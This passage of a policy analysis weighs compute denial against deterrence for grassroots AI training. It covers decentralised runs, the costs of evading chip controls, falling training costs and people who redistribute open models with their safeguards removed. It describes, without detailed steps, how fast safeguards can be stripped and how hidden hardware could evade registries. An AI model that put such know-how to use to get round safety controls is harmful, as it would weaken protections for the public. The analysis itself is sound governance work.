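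Bitcoin grew much larger because it pays people. A decentralised AI network could pay people too, but it would have to earn the money or keep persuading investors that its tokens were worth buying. Bitcoin's machines would not help because they are built for a different task.

From these comparisons, Epoch AI estimates that today's decentralised networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, and that rapid growth might last another three to six years. It still thinks the networks are unlikely to match the largest companies this decade. Those companies can build data centres that train more efficiently, and Kryś and colleagues add that the companies can adopt any useful technique the decentralised projects invent.

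Denial, though, depends on whether grassroots groups can train a dangerous model, not on whether they can catch up with the leading companies. A model that can help someone make a weapon remains dangerous after the companies have built better ones, and the compute needed for a given ability falls over time. If decentralised training reached 10^25 FLOP, a government relying on compute controls would have reason to worry even if the leading companies were using a thousand times as much compute.

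### Who takes part

Most of the organisers are start-ups with investors. By July 2025, six of the best-known companies in the field had raised a total of about $145 million, according to Kryś and colleagues. Nous Research had raised $50 million and Prime Intellect $20 million. Their founders speak at conferences and put their names on technical reports, partly because they need to attract contributors and money.

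Most people could not afford to join the Covenant run. Cruz estimates that renting one peer's hardware costs $50 an hour, or $36,000 a month. He concedes that anyone could join in principle, but says "almost no one can join". His company sells a rival approach, in which a participant can rent a single chip for as little as $1.25 an hour, so he has an interest in the comparison. The hardware requirement comes from the Covenant team's own report.

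At the same price of $50 an hour, the whole run would cost roughly $1.6 million. A contributing peer processed about 12 million tokens in each round of about 21 minutes, so training on 1.1 trillion tokens took about 33,000 peer-hours. Including peers whose updates Gauntlet did not select would bring the total to about $2.4 million. Staff, failed experiments and earlier test runs would add more. This is within reach of a wealthy individual but not of a few friends with ordinary jobs.

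Peers who rent chips at that price presumably expect to earn the money back in tokens. Some may also believe in open AI, but few would keep spending $36,000 a month on principle alone. This makes them very different from the committed releaser in the case for denial, whose reward does not depend on being paid.

Even the network was less decentralised than its supporters hoped. In April 2026 Covenant AI left Bittensor, complaining that Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of the network, still had authority over it. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, said the network's governance contradicted its commitment to decentralisation, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Bittensor's token fell 15 per cent that day. Dare was a party to the dispute, so his account may be one-sided. But if one person could control the network, a court could summon that person.

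### What this means for punishment

These projects suggest that groups able to train a model are usually also exposed to legal action. Covenant AI, Pluralis, Macrocosmos and Open Athena are all named organizations with staff and assets, so q and S in the decision rule are both high for the people who run them. If a government banned such training, it could probably stop most of these projects by sending a legal letter.

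The peers are harder to identify but may be easier to deter. Their B is mainly the profit they expect. If a peer clears $1,000 a month after paying for hardware, a 5 per cent monthly chance of a $25,000 fine would make taking part a bad investment, because the fine would cost $1,250 a month on average. A government could also reduce B directly by stopping exchanges from converting the tokens into ordinary money.

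Some of the necessary services are easy to find as well. Covenant's peers exchanged their updates through storage accounts at Cloudflare, a large American internet company. They also had to buy or rent scarce chips from someone. The blockchain kept a public record of their account numbers, which Lidin and colleagues used to count the peers. The record doesn't name the account owners, but investigators can try to trace an owner who cashes in the tokens.

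Open projects survive the loss of individual members, unlike the ten-person project in the earlier example. An average of about 24 peers submitted updates in each round, and the system used the updates from about 17 of them. If half of the 24 had left and nobody had replaced them, training could have continued but would have taken about 40 per cent longer. Prosecuting a few peers would therefore achieve little unless it frightened many others, so it makes more sense to pursue the organisers.

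That would become harder if projects could run without organisers. Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no training system was fully decentralised, though some developers were aiming for it. The newer Pluralis system still relies on a central service to admit machines and on other services run by the company to save and monitor the model. A group could copy the published software and operate it under pseudonyms, but it would have to persuade contributors to risk their own money on a stranger's promise.

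### The cost of avoiding compute controls

The projects described so far had no reason to hide. Rahman estimates that a determined developer under strict controls could use unregistered hardware in many places to pass the thresholds of 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP for about $1.6 million, $31 million and $3.8 billion, respectively.

The lowest figure would worry supporters of the draft treaty, since many people and organisations have that much money. The highest is far more than any grassroots group could afford. All three are hardware prices for a well-resourced developer and exclude staff and failed attempts. They also come from a simulation whose main efficiency assumptions rest on experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters. Covenant-72B is the largest real run available to test the simulation. Rahman considers the general conclusion robust but the exact figures uncertain at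 the largest scales.

He thinks governments could close much of the gap by combining several measures, and he rates how well each would work against groups without state backing.

| Measure | Effectiveness against non-state groups | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location verification | High | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Very low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Low |

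These ratings are Rahman's judgements, since nobody has tried the measures against decentralised training. The registry's rating follows from the amount of hardware required. Decentralised training is less efficient than training in one data centre, so a group needs more chips to reach the same result. A registry that covers most of the world's supply is therefore more likely to include them.

But current chips do not have the location feature, and manufacturers could not add it to many of those already in use. The high rating therefore applies only once new chips have replaced most of the old ones. A register of data-centre chips would also miss consumer graphics cards like those that trained Pluralis-8B. Adding every gaming computer to the register would make the burden much greater than "low".

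Whistleblower programmes could start sooner because they need no new hardware. They would be based on an American scheme for financial crime, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of any resulting penalty. The US Senate has passed a bill that would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal exports of AI chips. Rahman reasons that a decentralised operation needs many people to buy, install and maintain equipment, and any of them might report it.

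Rewards for informants should work well against a large secret project with hired staff. They would add little against an open project such as Covenant-72B, because the organisers announce it themselves. A small group of committed friends would be the hardest to reach, because it has few members who could inform, and they may care more about the cause than the money. But such a group would also struggle to assemble enough chips, so the registry would matter more.

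The United States and Russia set a precedent for inspections by visiting each other's nuclear facilities. Inspections can provide strong evidence once the authorities suspect a particular building, and what inspectors find there may lead them to other sites. They work better for a warehouse full of servers than for several hundred graphics cards in private homes. So far, though, the home computers have produced only an 8.6-billion-parameter model.

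## How long does denial last as training costs fall?

Training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year, so a group that can't afford a dangerous capability now may be able to afford it later. Widely used estimates imply that a group could afford a capability that now costs a hundred times its budget in a little over three years. Some newer estimates imply less than two years, while a treaty that slowed research might stretch the delay to ten years.

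### Two costs that move in opposite directions

The cost of training the best models is rising. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, put the computing cost of OpenAI's GPT-3 at about $4.6 million in 2020 and cite a report that GPT-4 cost up to $100 million in 2023. Rahman uses a growth rate of 3.5-fold a year for the cost of training frontier models.

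The cost of training an AI model to any fixed level of capability is falling. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program that correctly classified 93 per cent of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz and colleagues also note that in 2022 the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of the original training cost. Costs fall because chips perform more operations per dollar and because better methods need fewer operations.

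Denial of a dangerous capability depends on the falling cost, so the billions that leading companies spend on their latest models offer little protection.

### Calculating the delay

If a capability costs C to train today and a group can raise M, the group has to wait

T = log(C/M) / log(h × g)

years, where h is the yearly improvement in computing per dollar and g is the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency. The table shows the wait for a capability that costs $100 million and a group that can raise $1 million. The slowed rates are those that Rahman assumes under a restrictive treaty like the one drafted by Scher and colleagues.

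| Scenario | Hardware (h) | Algorithms (g) | Yearly fall in cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current rates | 1.37 | 3 | 4.1-fold | 3.3 years |
| Faster algorithms | 1.37 | 6 | 8.2-fold | 2.2 years |
| Only hardware slowed | 1.06 | 3 | 3.2-fold | 4.0 years |
| Only algorithms slowed | 1.37 | 1.5 | 2.1-fold | 6.4 years |
| Both slowed | 1.06 | 1.5 | 1.6-fold | 9.9 years |

A higher starting price adds little delay. At current rates, a capability that cost $1 billion instead of $100 million would stay out of the group's reach for only 1.6 years longer. Controls that made chips ten times as expensive for the group would also add a one-time delay of 1.6 years.

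Slowing the rates of hardware and algorithmic progress works much better. Slowing hardware progress alone adds about eight months to the delay, while slowing algorithmic progress alone adds about three years. This is why the draft treaty restricts research as well as chips.

The slowed rates are assumptions, which Rahman chose after corresponding with Scher and colleagues. Their draft is meant to stop progress altogether, but Rahman thinks a partial slowdown is more realistic. Nobody knows whether governments could achieve even that, since research results are easier to copy and hide than chips.

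Slower progress would also help a group trying to evade the rules. When methods improve quickly, a long training run is wasteful, because a shorter run that starts later will overtake it. Rahman calculates that the longest sensible run is about four and a half months at current rates and about two years at the slowed rates. A group with its own chips could therefore get about five times as much compute from them in a single run, but it would have to stay hidden for five times as long.

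The formula also leaves out staff, data and failed experiments. It assumes that the group can use every improvement immediately and pays what a company would pay. Rahman estimates that training over ordinary internet connections costs about three times as much as training in one place, which would add about nine months to the wait. On the other hand, a group whose budget doubled every year would wait only 2.2 years at current rates.

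### How fast algorithms improve

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and others. The rate is based on models from 2012 to 2023 and applies only to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a different method. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, then assumed that

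capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is how much a model gains from extra compute and b is the quality of the methods used to train it. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

The result depends heavily on k, and the estimate of k could be based on only three generations of Meta's Llama models. Llama 2 implies a fourfold yearly gain and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one. With statistical error included, the range runs from no gain to a fiftyfold gain.

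Both studies concentrate on progress at the frontier, but catch-up is more relevant to denial. Catch-up is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after somebody first reaches it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates this rate by tracking over time the least compute that any model had used to reach each of a series of test scores. The resulting estimate is 16- or 60-fold a year, depending on the averaging method. The post's overall estimate is about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure for the next year is between 2- and 200-fold.

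The method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is noisy. Its results for individual scores range from about twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, and some rest on only two or three models. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who also worked on the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the tests and that reasoning models move some of the cost from training to use. But he agreed that threefold is too low an estimate of catch-up progress.

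Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the available estimates and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. It warns that the data are poor and that the 2024 estimate could be several times too high because of a questionable assumption that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Delay for a hundredfold gap |
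|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 paper | 3-fold | 3.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 2.2 years (14.6 to 1.1) |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 1.8 years (4.6 to 1.1) |
| MIRI | 20-fold (2 to 200) | 1.4 years (4.6 to 0.8) |

All the delays in the table assume that hardware keeps improving 1.37-fold a year. The threefold rate is probably too slow for this purpose, because it leaves out the later stages of training, where much recent progress has come from. For a capable, well-informed developer, a delay of two years is a better central guess than three.

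Covenant-72B, the decentralised model released in March 2026, roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which Meta had released 32 months earlier, and used a little over half as much compute. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls threefold a year, Covenant-72B should have needed only about a nineteenth as much as Llama 2 70B. Decentralised training wastes some compute, and a single run cannot establish a trend, but the result suggests that grassroots groups fall well behind the best available methods.

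### Whether small developers gain less

An average rate could also mislead if new methods help large training runs more than small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing improvements one at a time from a small modern language model and measuring how much more compute it then needed.

Most of the improvements each cut training compute by less than half. Together, the tested changes made training 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying their individual gains gives 21.7. Even with generous allowances for improvements that could not be tested, the total gain at small scale was under a hundredfold. Ho's 2024 paper had estimated a 22,000-fold gain over the same period.

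Gundlach and colleagues attribute much of the difference to scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, is more efficient than the older LSTM, and its advantage grows with compute. In their experiments, it was about 8 times as efficient at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher level. Extrapolated to the larger training runs of 2023, their results imply a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. For very small runs, of around 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold over a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to hardware.

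If new training methods continue to help less at smaller scales, that helps denial, because a group that reaches an old capability with less compute is working at a smaller scale. The first tenfold cut in training cost might therefore come quickly and the next one more slowly.

But the effect is unlikely to protect against the groups that matter here. A run of 10^16 FLOP would take ten seconds on the imaginary chip in the earlier examples. Covenant-72B used nearly 50 million times as much compute as that, and about 37 times as much as the 2023 runs for which Gundlach and colleagues calculate the 3,360-fold gain. A group training at that scale would get most of the benefit of methods that favour large runs.

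The evidence is also thin. Epoch AI points out that Gundlach and colleagues' experiments used no more than 10^18 FLOP and that their study extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude. Epoch also thinks that much of the recent progress came from better training data, which the study did not test. Better data can help small developers as well as large ones, if they can get it.

Compute limits could also slow research itself. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that some methods bring little benefit, or even worsen performance, until developers use them in large runs. Researchers confined to small clusters might never discover that these methods work. Gundlach and colleagues therefore expect that regulatory limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress. A compute cap would then reduce g as well as the amount of compute a group could use.

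That effect might not last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that under a long-term limit on compute, researchers might develop methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. A treaty that capped compute without restricting research could therefore encourage the methods that a grassroots group would want.

Secrecy might slow small developers more reliably. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and data in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) concludes that small developers would catch up much more slowly if companies kept their innovations to themselves, but would still catch up eventually if some progress was shared. Some is currently shared, because open-weight developers usually publish at least part of their methods.

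### Distillation as a shortcut

A group can save more compute through distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a better one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original model's performance with 3 per cent of its training compute. A saving of that size would cut the cost of the $100 million capability to about $3 million, and the group with $1 million could afford it after about nine months instead of 3.3 years.

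The example is old and involves a small model, so the saving for a modern one could be quite different. Multiplying the saving by MIRI's 20-fold rate would count some of it twice, because that estimate already includes distilled models. Ho and colleagues excluded them, which is one reason to expect real catch-up to be faster than their central figure.

Distillation also requires a capable model to copy from. If distillation accounts for most of the fall in training costs, stopping the original model would stop the cheap copies too, as a reader of MIRI's post pointed out. Denial would then depend more on what leading companies build and whom they let use it than on the price of chips.

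### What the leaders gain from cheaper training

*Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) described two effects of needing less data to train a model, and Pilz and colleagues applied the same idea to compute. Under the access effect, more people can reach a given level of performance because it costs less. Under the performance effect, anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model.

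If a company spends $100 million on training, a group spends $1 million, and training costs fall 4.1-fold a year for both, the group can match the company's first model after 3.3 years. By then, the same $100 million buys the company the equivalent of 100 times as much compute, so it is still 100 times ahead. If the company's spending also grows 3.5-fold a year, the gap widens to nearly 6,000-fold over the same period.

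The leaders therefore discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and they will usually have a better model by the time a grassroots group matches their old one. Pilz and colleagues think companies could use that advantage defensively. For example, a leading model might find a software flaw before a weaker one does, leaving time to repair it. The company can also run far more copies of its model than an attacker can afford.

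Defending with a more capable model works best if that model has to beat the attacker's, as when both are searching for the same flaw. Pilz and colleagues add that defenders may need legal permission to work inside sensitive networks, and that scanning private messages for manipulation would raise serious privacy concerns.

The defenders' advantage shrinks when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, after which the leaders had almost nothing left to gain and everyone else could catch up. If a dangerous task had a similar ceiling, the attackers' models would eventually be as good as the defenders'.

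For some capabilities, even a large lead may not help. Suppose a model needs a certain level of skill to guide a novice through making a pathogen. Once a group can train a model at that level, the novice has enough help, however far ahead the best company is. Writing about proteins, Pilz and colleagues similarly argue that a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. The company's lead helps in such cases only if it has already produced a vaccine, treatment or other protection.

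Whether denial needs to last depends on the harm. Denial can end safely when defenders with better models can reliably protect everyone else, but it has to continue as long as an attacker with a merely adequate model can do damage that nobody can prevent or repair.

### Small models on ordinary computers

Denial by cost has already ended for several less extreme harms. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) examined more than 5,000 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and found that the model size needed to average 35 per cent on six tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. That was a middling score, since the best model on the leaderboard scored 52 per cent.

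Puri, who works at RAND, then estimated the hardware needed for disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns modelled on real cases. Most could run on a single Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, or on an Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop computer chip. Neither was subject to American export controls. Ten V100s, which cost thousands of dollars second-hand, would be more than enough for every campaign, even on the upper estimates.

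The estimates assume that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for the job. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved this, but cites some supporting evidence. In one experiment, open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. In another, people recognised synthetic voices from lightweight models only about 60 per cent of the time.

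These findings are better evidence about the cost of running models than about the cost of training them. A model a tenth of the size costs just as much to train if its developer uses ten times as much text. High scores may also reflect training on test material. But anyone can run a small model once somebody else has paid to train it.

This shows that a capability can spread to home computers even if no grassroots group can train a model that has it, though it does not show that a small model can help a novice make a biological weapon.

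### Why compute thresholds have to move

As training costs fall, a law that applies above a fixed amount of compute cannot for long both pick out the leading companies and block a particular dangerous capability. To keep picking out the leading companies, the threshold has to rise, because the largest runs grow about fivefold a year and ordinary developers will eventually pass any fixed number. But it has to fall to keep blocking the capability, because better algorithms can reach that capability with less compute.

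The training limit would have to fall steeply. Suppose a capability takes 10^24 FLOP today, the level at which the draft treaty bans training. After three years of threefold annual progress, it would take 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, which the imaginary chip could perform in a little over a year. After three years of tenfold annual progress, it would take 10^21 FLOP, or 12 days on the same chip. Gains might be smaller at that scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, but the limit would still have to fall.

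Governments would have to watch more hardware as the threshold fell. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needs 10,000 H100 chips at first, but only about 1,000 two years later. It concludes that the amount of monitored compute must grow over time or be large from the start. A regime that had to follow the threshold down to single chips would need to inspect homes and small offices.

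Lower limits would also catch harmless work. Puri measured ordinary tasks such as predicting protein structures, transcribing calls and training recommendation systems, and found that each used more compute than any of the harmful campaigns, so a limit low enough to prevent those campaigns would also block these tasks. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, writes that supporters of thresholds say the thresholds should change over time, but that it is unclear what evidence or procedure governments would use to change them.

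Some specialised models take far less compute to train than any threshold. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP, or 28 hours on the imaginary chip. Pilz and colleagues worry that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. The lapsed American order set a lower threshold for biological models, 10^23 FLOP, but even that was a thousand times more than AlphaFold used.

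### What the delay is for

Denial that relies on high training costs therefore only delays access to a capability. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people the "critical period". How much this period helps depends on what governments and companies do during it.

Defensive priorities would depend on the type of harm. For software, companies could use their best models to find flaws and help system owners fix them. For biology, governments could require companies that make DNA to screen their orders, and could control the laboratory equipment an attacker would need. The biological controls would still work after a released model had spread, because making a pathogen takes materials and equipment as well as knowledge.

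Denial has to last until the defences are ready. If they took five years to build and training costs fell 4.1-fold a year, the capability would have to cost about $1.2 billion at the start for the group with $1 million to be unable to afford it until then. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, it would have to cost about $480 billion. Cost alone is therefore unlikely to provide five years of protection, and governments would need to slow research, keep the most important methods secret or build the defences faster.

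The delay begins when a developer first reaches the capability, even if no one has noticed it. Pilz and colleagues warn that some dangerous abilities may be discovered only after a model is widely available. If testing takes a year to reveal one, almost a third of a 3.3-year delay has passed. They recommend that governments require leading developers to test for such abilities and share what they find.

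If no adequate defence is possible, the delay would have to last indefinitely, and controls would have to become stricter every year to keep the same capability out of reach. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments prepare for this by planning measures such as moratoria on specific areas of research, but they doubt that anyone could fully control the spread even with such measures. The delay also depends on each group having to train the model itself, so it ends as soon as a company publishes the weights, however much the training cost.

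## Do grassroots groups matter mainly as redistributors?

For general-purpose language models, grassroots groups matter mainly as redistributors. Companies publish far better models than any grassroots group has trained, and volunteers then copy those models, shrink them and remove their safeguards. This work makes a published model harder to withdraw and easier to use, but rarely more capable. Grassroots groups matter more in their own right when somebody leaks a withheld model, or when a harmful model is specialised enough for one person to train cheaply.

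### What companies publish and what groups train

Covenant-72B roughly matched a model that Meta had released 32 months earlier. Companies' best open-weight models are much closer to the frontier. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that they trailed the best closed models by about four months. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in July that the lag on cyber tasks was four to seven months. According to Commey, it had been six to ten months in the institute's tests of January to September 2025. The institute considers its evidence on long, multi-stage attacks weaker than its evidence on short tasks.

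The gap is smaller still on some tests. OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on practical knowledge of risky biological work before releasing it in August 2025. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's best closed models, as Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Moonshot concedes that Kimi K3 trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but says it beat some closed models at rebuilding software projects from scratch, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

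Suppose all the companies stopped publishing weights on the same day. The best public model would start about four months behind the closed frontier and fall another month behind every month. After 28 months it would be 32 months behind, as far as Covenant-72B was behind Llama 2. During those 28 months, redistributors could spread better models than groups like Covenant's could train, if those groups stayed equally far behind. The period would probably be longer, because Llama 2 itself trailed the best closed models of 2023. A much larger grassroots run could shorten it.

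Redistributors also tend to use whatever models companies have recently released. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a report by the AI security company 10a Labs, tracked modified models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. Roughly three-quarters of them descended from models by Meta, Google, Mistral or Alibaba. The share of new ones with Chinese origins rose from 1 per cent in early 2024 to 55 per cent by the second quarter of 2025. 10a Labs attributes the rise mainly to the wide use of Alibaba's Qwen models, and found little sign that modifiers preferred Chinese models as such.

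### Smaller versions and removed safeguards

Between January 2024 and early March 2026, 10a Labs counted 3,471 original models without safeguards and 8,164 compressed copies of such models, or about 2.4 copies for each original. The people who removed safeguards were mostly different from those who repackaged the resulting models. At least 1,055 accounts removed safeguards and at least 1,011 repackaged models, but only 24 per cent of the accounts that removed safeguards also did repackaging.

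The compressed copies let people run a model on a laptop or gaming computer. 10a Labs argues that most application developers cannot readily use a model until somebody compresses and mirrors it. The company found 1,643 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended models without safeguards. Of these, 43 per cent mentioned Ollama, a service that can download and start a model with one command, and 14 per cent mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. The number of new projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began before the supply of altered models jumped, which suggests that convenience mattered more than supply, although interest in AI applications was growing anyway.

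Removing safeguards has become easy as well as common. Journalists at the Financial Times removed them from one of Meta's Llama models in less than ten minutes, without special hardware, according to The Insider's *FT*, a Russian-language summary of the newspaper's reporting. The creator of an automated tool told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded over 13 million times in total. Those are his own figures, but 10a Labs also found a sharp rise, from about 89 original altered models a month before the tool appeared in late 2025 to about 338 a month afterwards.

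An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 models without safeguards among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. The number of new such models rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. The two studies used different methods, so their totals can't be added together. 10a Labs used an AI model to classify its findings and did not have people check the results.

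Download figures also exaggerate what volunteers contributed. The models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* averaged 15,461 downloads, but fewer than 8 per cent had more than 10,000. The most downloaded, with about 20 million, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, which Mistral itself had published. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people download OpenAI's original gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of gpt-oss versions without safeguards are also available.

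Ready-made versions probably matter most to casual users, since anyone willing to spend ten minutes could get nearly the same result from the official file.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. It sent the weights only to researchers who applied for them and accepted a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent link that let people download the weights from one another's computers. Somebody else proposed adding the link to Meta's page on GitHub.

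Meta sent takedown notices to sites that hosted or linked to the files. Some copies disappeared, but the torrent kept circulating. Within weeks, volunteers had compressed the smaller models enough to run on laptops, and Stanford researchers had turned the smallest into a chatbot called Alpaca for less than $600. In July, Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download, so most people no longer had a reason to look for the leaked files.

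The leak of Meta's LLaMA model is the clearest example of redistributors making a restricted model public. They did it within days and at almost no cost, and the uploader was unlikely to be punished because they were anonymous. But Meta had already given copies to many people outside the company, any of whom could pass them on, so the leak is weak evidence about what would happen to a model that never left its developer's servers.

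### Withdrawn models that survived

Later withdrawals have had similar results. In April 2024 researchers at Microsoft published a model called WizardLM-2 and soon took it down, saying they had missed a required test for toxic output. Users who had already downloaded it uploaded copies to Hugging Face. More recently, an account that had published 936 compressed copies of models without safeguards disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs reports that copies remain available elsewhere.

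The best measurements concern image generators. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) studied 23,947 models whose makers advertised them for purposes that hosting sites prohibit or restrict, mostly sexual images and copyrighted characters. They counted copies on different sites separately. One site, CivArchive, listed 8,318 of these models and linked to copies stored elsewhere. People could still download 997 of those 8,318 after they had disappeared from Civitai, the site that first hosted them. The day after Civitai tightened its rules in April 2025, a large number of models appeared on CivArchive.

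The 997 are a share of what the archive listed, not of everything Civitai removed, so these figures do not give the survival rate of banned models. They do show how few people an archive needs. Only 424 accounts had uploaded the 3,820 different model files that CivArchive linked to on Hugging Face.

Some volunteers are also preparing for future bans. *LibreAGI* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for AI developers, describes a members-only site of that name whose users store open models and share them by torrent. Members earn four times the usual credit for sharing a model when only one copy remains. At the end of November 2026 the site listed 33 models, 23 of them without safeguards. Hugging Face still offered all the originals, so nobody had yet needed the archive. Another site, Pirate Face, advertises torrents that "can never be taken down", but a torrent works only while somebody with the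 complete file keeps sharing it.

### Hardware and hosts

The most capable open models are also the hardest to run. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1,400 gigabytes, more than the combined memory of the sixteen H100 chips that the draft treaty would let people own without registration. Commey observes that a "downloadable" model is still far from "usable" for anyone without the 64 or more accelerators that Moonshot recommends.

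Money can close much of that distance. At the rental price Cruz gave for Covenant's hardware, 64 chips would cost about $400 an hour, or just under $10,000 a day. Someone who wanted a few answers could instead pay a company that already runs an open model. The AI Security Institute estimated that, at advertised prices, a simulated network attack using 100 million tokens would cost about $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus models. Either way, the user must deal with a company that keeps records and can refuse business, so running the largest models anonymously is much harder than copying them.

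Volunteers concentrate on smaller models. In 10a Labs' data, 41 per cent of entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The entire LibreAGI archive is about 936 gigabytes, less than a compressed copy of Kimi K3. The estimated four-month lag therefore describes the best models that companies publish, and the typical model on a hobbyist's laptop is considerably weaker. But the difference may shrink as small models improve, and some capable models are already fairly easy to run. The larger gpt-oss model, for example, needs only one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

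Most users also depend on a few services. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how people use open language models, calls Hugging Face the primary destination for them. Three accounts there produced 52 per cent of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that only 7 per cent of downloads went to models that had been through at least two rounds of modification.

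### Grassroots groups among other actors

Zhang's taxonomy, a master's project at Tsinghua University, rates people who might misuse AI on their technical skill, knowledge of the relevant field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Each of these six attributes has four or five levels, which for money run from under $1,000 to over $10 million. The table below uses four of the attributes. The first three rows extend the taxonomy to people who release models, and the last two are Zhang's own examples of people who intend harm.

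| Actor | AI skill | Knowledge of weapons or hacking | Organisation | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | Basic | None needed | One person | Under $1,000 |
| Modifier | Basic with an automated tool, otherwise expert | None needed | One person or a small group | Usually under $50,000 |
| Organisers of a run like Covenant-72B | Expert | None needed | A company and at least 70 contributors | $1 million to $10 million |
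| Radicalised microbiology researcher | Can run a model | Graduate training | One person | Under $1,000 |
| Criminal hacking group | Can build tools around a model | Basic concepts | Five people | $50,000 to $1 million |

A copier needs almost no skill or money because the company that trained the model has already supplied both. The microbiologist has knowledge and access to a university laboratory, but not the skill to alter a model's weights. Someone else can provide an altered model without meeting the microbiologist or sharing the same aims. Redistributors can therefore be dangerous even if they have neither the means nor the wish to hurt anyone.

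The taxonomy measures what people can do but not why they do it, so a would-be martyr and a hobbyist seeking admiration would get the same profile if they had the same resources. It also has no attribute for anonymity. Choosing between denial and punishment requires knowing both the releaser's motive and whether they are anonymous. The taxonomy can therefore show who might use a released model, but not whether a threat would deter the person who releases it.

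### What this means for strategy

The effect of punishing redistributors depends largely on what the companies have done first.

| Upstream situation | What redistributors can spread | Effect of punishing them |
|---|---|---|
| A company publishes the weights | The original, compressed copies and versions without safeguards | Makes altered versions less convenient to find |
| Every company keeps comparable weights secure | Only older or weaker public models | Does not affect access to the withheld model |
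| A company withholds the weights, but they leak | A model that the public could not otherwise download | Useful if it prevents the first upload, much less useful later |

When a company publishes its weights, arresting every redistributor would still leave the official download in place. An upstream release raises a copier's chance of success (p in the decision rule) from almost zero to almost one. For people who are anonymous or committed, no realistic change in the expected punishment (qS) is likely to matter as much. This supports the advocates of denial, as long as every company that could release such a model holds back.

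10a Labs sees more promise in acting against redistributors than against the thousand or so people who remove safeguards. Three accounts make half the compressed copies, so it reasons that changes there would affect availability more. This is plausible for casual users, and pressure on hosts could reduce availability without identifying anyone. But compression is largely automated, so other volunteers could take over the work. The copies that outlasted the deleted account also suggest the effect on determined users would be small.

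Redistributors matter most in the first hours or days after a company regrets a release. If the company and the main hosts act before many people have downloaded the file, they may contain it. The company has more time if the file is very large, because fewer people can store it. Threatening volunteers is unlikely to work quickly enough to help.

### When grassroots groups matter independently

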